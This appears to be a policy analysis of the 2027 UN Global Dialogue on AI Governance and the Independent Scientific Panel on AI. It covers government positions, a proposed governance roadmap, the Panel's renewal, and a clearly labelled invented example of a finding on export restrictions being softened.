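The resolution names two inputs to the consultations: the summaries of the previous Dialogues and "contributions from other stakeholders". It does not name the Panel's report. Any government can still quote the report, and the Co-Chairs can circulate it, but a government that wants to exclude it can argue that the resolution does not list it. The UN says that the Panel's next annual report "will inform the 2027 Dialogue", but that statement does not cover the consultations.

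The Panel might count as one of the "other stakeholders", but its report would then have the same standing as a letter from a company. The Co-Chairs' summary is therefore the safest way to get the Panel's findings into the agreed text. If the Co-Chairs leave a finding out, some government has to care enough to raise it again.

Leaving the report off the list arguably protects its findings from negotiation. If governments had to base their text on the report, delegations would argue about what it says and might soon argue over the findings themselves, as they do when they approve IPCC summaries. Without that requirement, governments have no reason to rewrite the report, although they can ignore it.

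The Center on International Cooperation wants the Co-Chairs to use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass". The Co-Chairs could do this without exposing the findings to bargaining if, for example, Panel members explained the evidence on each priority area, answered factual questions and left the room before governments started to negotiate.

### What governments want

Governments are paying far more attention to AI, but they do not agree on what the UN should do about it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Dialogue's first Co-Chairs wrote in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

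#### The United States and China

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. In September he told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He would probably see common understandings as that kind of drift.

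Even so, the United States has not abandoned all cooperation. It sent a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), and it has made a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. In 2027 it could join the consultations and try to keep the text vague. It could also stay away, which would make a firmer text easier to agree, but that text would lack the support of the country with about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

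China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues reported that 29 countries, none of them Western, had signed the agreement to establish it. China can therefore pursue through another organisation what it does not get from the UN.

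*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from Fudan University in China, praises the Preliminary Report for giving countries a common starting point and calls for early study of export controls on chips and critical minerals. This is not the Chinese government's official position, and the government might be less keen on a study that also covered its own controls.

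#### The European Union and the Group of 77

In Geneva the European Union called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The Group of 77 and China wanted the next phase to bring more money for training and infrastructure.

The Group's priority, capacity-building, has the better chance of getting into the text because the 2027 consultations are among governments. Tanner and colleagues noted that, in the more than 1,500 written submissions sent to the organisers before the first Dialogue, governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. EJIL: Talk! also saw universal access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments.

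The Panel's findings on the concentration of computing power are therefore more likely to enter the agreed text than its findings on unreliable safeguards. A text that used only the findings on computing power would contain nothing false but would give a misleading picture of the evidence.

#### The people in charge

Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea will lead the consultations. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) noted that South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Any Co-Chair would represent a state with its own interests, and Cha has to agree on each draft with Williams. The Co-Chairs could reassure other governments by publishing every draft, as Costa Rica and Spain did in 2025.

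A new Secretary-General takes over from Guterres in January 2027, four months before the Dialogue. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) called the choice of his successor critical. The successor will have no vote on the common understandings, but will control ODET and would propose any future list of Panel members. *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) pointed out that the UN's budget is also under strain. A Secretary-General looking for savings could weaken the Panel by moving a few of its support staff to other work.

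### New York University's roadmap

Some people want a firmer result than common understandings. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed that governments negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes:

- a common framework for testing the most advanced AI models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of public information
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
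- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to make national rules work together
- a paper on how to coordinate the institutions that deal with AI.

The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the outline and a year in roundtables based mainly on submissions from the Panel. They would then negotiate the text for six months and send it to the General Assembly.

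The roundtables are the best part of the plan because they would show governments the Panel's evidence before negotiations started, which the resolution does not require. Camelli and de Mooij would also have left scientific assessment entirely to the Panel.

But Camelli and de Mooij would have given the Panel work that the resolution does not. The Panel would help develop the testing framework, including disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements, and write technical briefs on safety thresholds. They described it as a body that validates safety data and recommends benchmarks, whereas the resolution asks it only to synthesise and analyse existing research.

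Suppose AI systems with a certain test score can guide a beginner through six of the ten steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure. The Panel can report this, but whether governments should block a system that can guide a beginner through four steps, or allow one that can do so for eight, depends on how much risk they accept and what they would lose by blocking it. If Panel members helped choose the limit, they would later have to assess whether their own limit worked.

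Regulators could draft the framework instead, and the Panel could report how reliable the tests are. Governments would get nearly the same help, and the Panel could still criticise the framework.

A full roadmap is unlikely to be ready for a September 2027 review. Twenty-four months from the proposal's publication is January 2028, and the first Dialogue did not produce a roadmap outline. The United Nations wanted the thematic sessions in Geneva to identify "possible priority actions", but the four areas of convergence listed by the UN Innovation Network are mostly general aims. Governments could still use the common understandings to pick one or two annexes for later negotiation.

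A firmer text would also put more pressure on the Panel, because a government has much more reason to fight a finding that could determine what its companies must disclose than one that affects a vague statement about cooperation.

### The renewal clause

Under the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference during the Compact review. According to Oweke, governments could renew the two bodies, add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, start work on a legal agreement on AI, or end the UN's work on the subject.

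They could also decide nothing. The resolution sets no expiry date for either body, but both would soon run into practical problems. It requires the Dialogue to meet "annually" but names host events only for 2026 and 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The word "annually" suggests that the mandate continues, but someone would still have to find a host event for 2028.

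The Panel would face a problem later, because all its members' terms end on 11 February 2029 and only the Assembly can appoint new members. The first selection took about four and a half months from the open call to the vote. If the review took place in August 2028, the UN would have just enough time to repeat the process, and a government that wanted to harm the Panel would only have to delay the selection.

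#### Ordinary accountability

Governments created the Panel and UN staff support it, so governments are entitled to review whether it is useful. A body that nobody could close would have little reason to correct its mistakes or publish its working procedures. The Assembly scheduled the review before it appointed any members, so scheduling it was not a punishment for what they wrote.

IT-Online reports that more than 500 submissions to the first Dialogue's consultations, about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue after July 2026.

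#### A reason for caution

Governments will judge the Panel soon after its first full report, which may contain findings that hurt their interests. The gap could be as short as four months.

Members have some personal protection, because the resolution contains no procedure for dismissing them before their terms end. The pressure therefore falls hardest on members who care about the Panel's survival. They may decide that one awkward paragraph is not worth putting the Panel at risk, and see leaving it out as good judgement.

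Governments are unlikely to abolish the Panel in an open vote, since only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members in February 2026. They are more likely to renew it on worse terms. The Assembly prefers to adopt resolutions of this kind without a vote, so a few governments can ask for concessions in return for not calling one. Some might demand a narrower list of subjects, and others the return of the plenary that negotiators dropped in 2025.

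Caution could also hurt the Panel, because governments that support it would find it hard to defend a report from which they learned nothing new. A finding that embarrasses one large state will often please another, which gives the Panel allies. The Panel is most vulnerable when several large states dislike the same finding.

The Assembly could ease the pressure by agreeing before May 2027 on what the review will examine, such as whether the Panel publishes on time, discloses its members' interests and corrects its errors. Governments could answer these questions without taking a position on the findings.

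### Example: a finding on export restrictions

This case is invented, though both the United States and China have restricted exports of goods that the AI industry needs, such as advanced chips and critical minerals. Suppose the Panel's 2027 report contains the following finding:

*Export restrictions have delayed new data centres by about a year in 30 countries at which they were not aimed. Four studies support this, one of them based on company data. Few studies test whether the restrictions have reduced dangerous uses of AI.*

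Many developing countries would welcome this, but the United States, China and several of their trading partners would not. But the finding is not a policy recommendation, and a government that supports the restrictions could reply that security justifies a year's delay abroad.

#### The Panel's choices

Panel members could publish the finding and state how strong the evidence is and whether any members dissent. They could soften it to "trade barriers can affect access to AI". Or they could leave it out, arguing that the restrictions serve military aims or that trade policy is a matter of governance. Both reasons are arguable, and the Panel could state them openly in its section on scope.

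If the Panel left out global supply chains without explanation, the omission would be easy to notice, because the Preliminary Report lists them among the gaps in the evidence. Members might have found too few good studies, so the omission would not prove that anyone had been afraid to address the topic.

#### The Dialogue Co-Chairs' choices

Williams and Cha may have to choose the Dialogue's main topics before they see the report. In that case, the Dialogue could have no session to discuss the finding, and the published programme would show this.

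After the meeting, they would have to decide how to describe it in their summary. To be accurate, they would need to say that the Panel reported a delay, that some governments disputed the evidence, and that others defended the restrictions. If they mentioned only "concerns about access", they would present a research finding as a complaint, and anyone who compared the summary with the Panel's report would see the difference.

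#### The governments' choices

Governments could properly challenge the finding by presenting a fifth study, or they could accept it and keep their restrictions. A sentence such as "governments noted the Panel's finding and differed on whether security justifies the delay" would record the political disagreement without changing the finding.

Softening is more likely, and it would probably happen in small steps. A finding that "export restrictions have delayed new data centres" could become "trade barriers affect access" in the summary, and "the importance of access to AI for all" in the common understandings. Each version is defensible, but the last no longer mentions a cause, so even the governments that imposed the restrictions could sign it.

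How much of this outsiders could see depends on the Co-Chairs:

| What a government does | Where it would show |
|---|---|
| Disputes the evidence at the Dialogue | Its statement and the UN recording |
| Has the finding removed from the common understandings | Successive drafts, if the Co-Chairs publish them |
| Stops funding the Panel | The donor list in the next report |
| Narrows the Panel's mandate at the review | The new resolution, compared with the 2025 text |

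Governments would do the most damage by making renewal depend on the Panel dropping the subject of export restrictions. If they wrote this condition into the new mandate, for example by excluding "trade and national security measures", it would be public, but a private warning to a few Panel members would be much harder to detect. The 2028 report might then leave out export restrictions, and readers could not tell why unless the Panel explained its choice of subjects.
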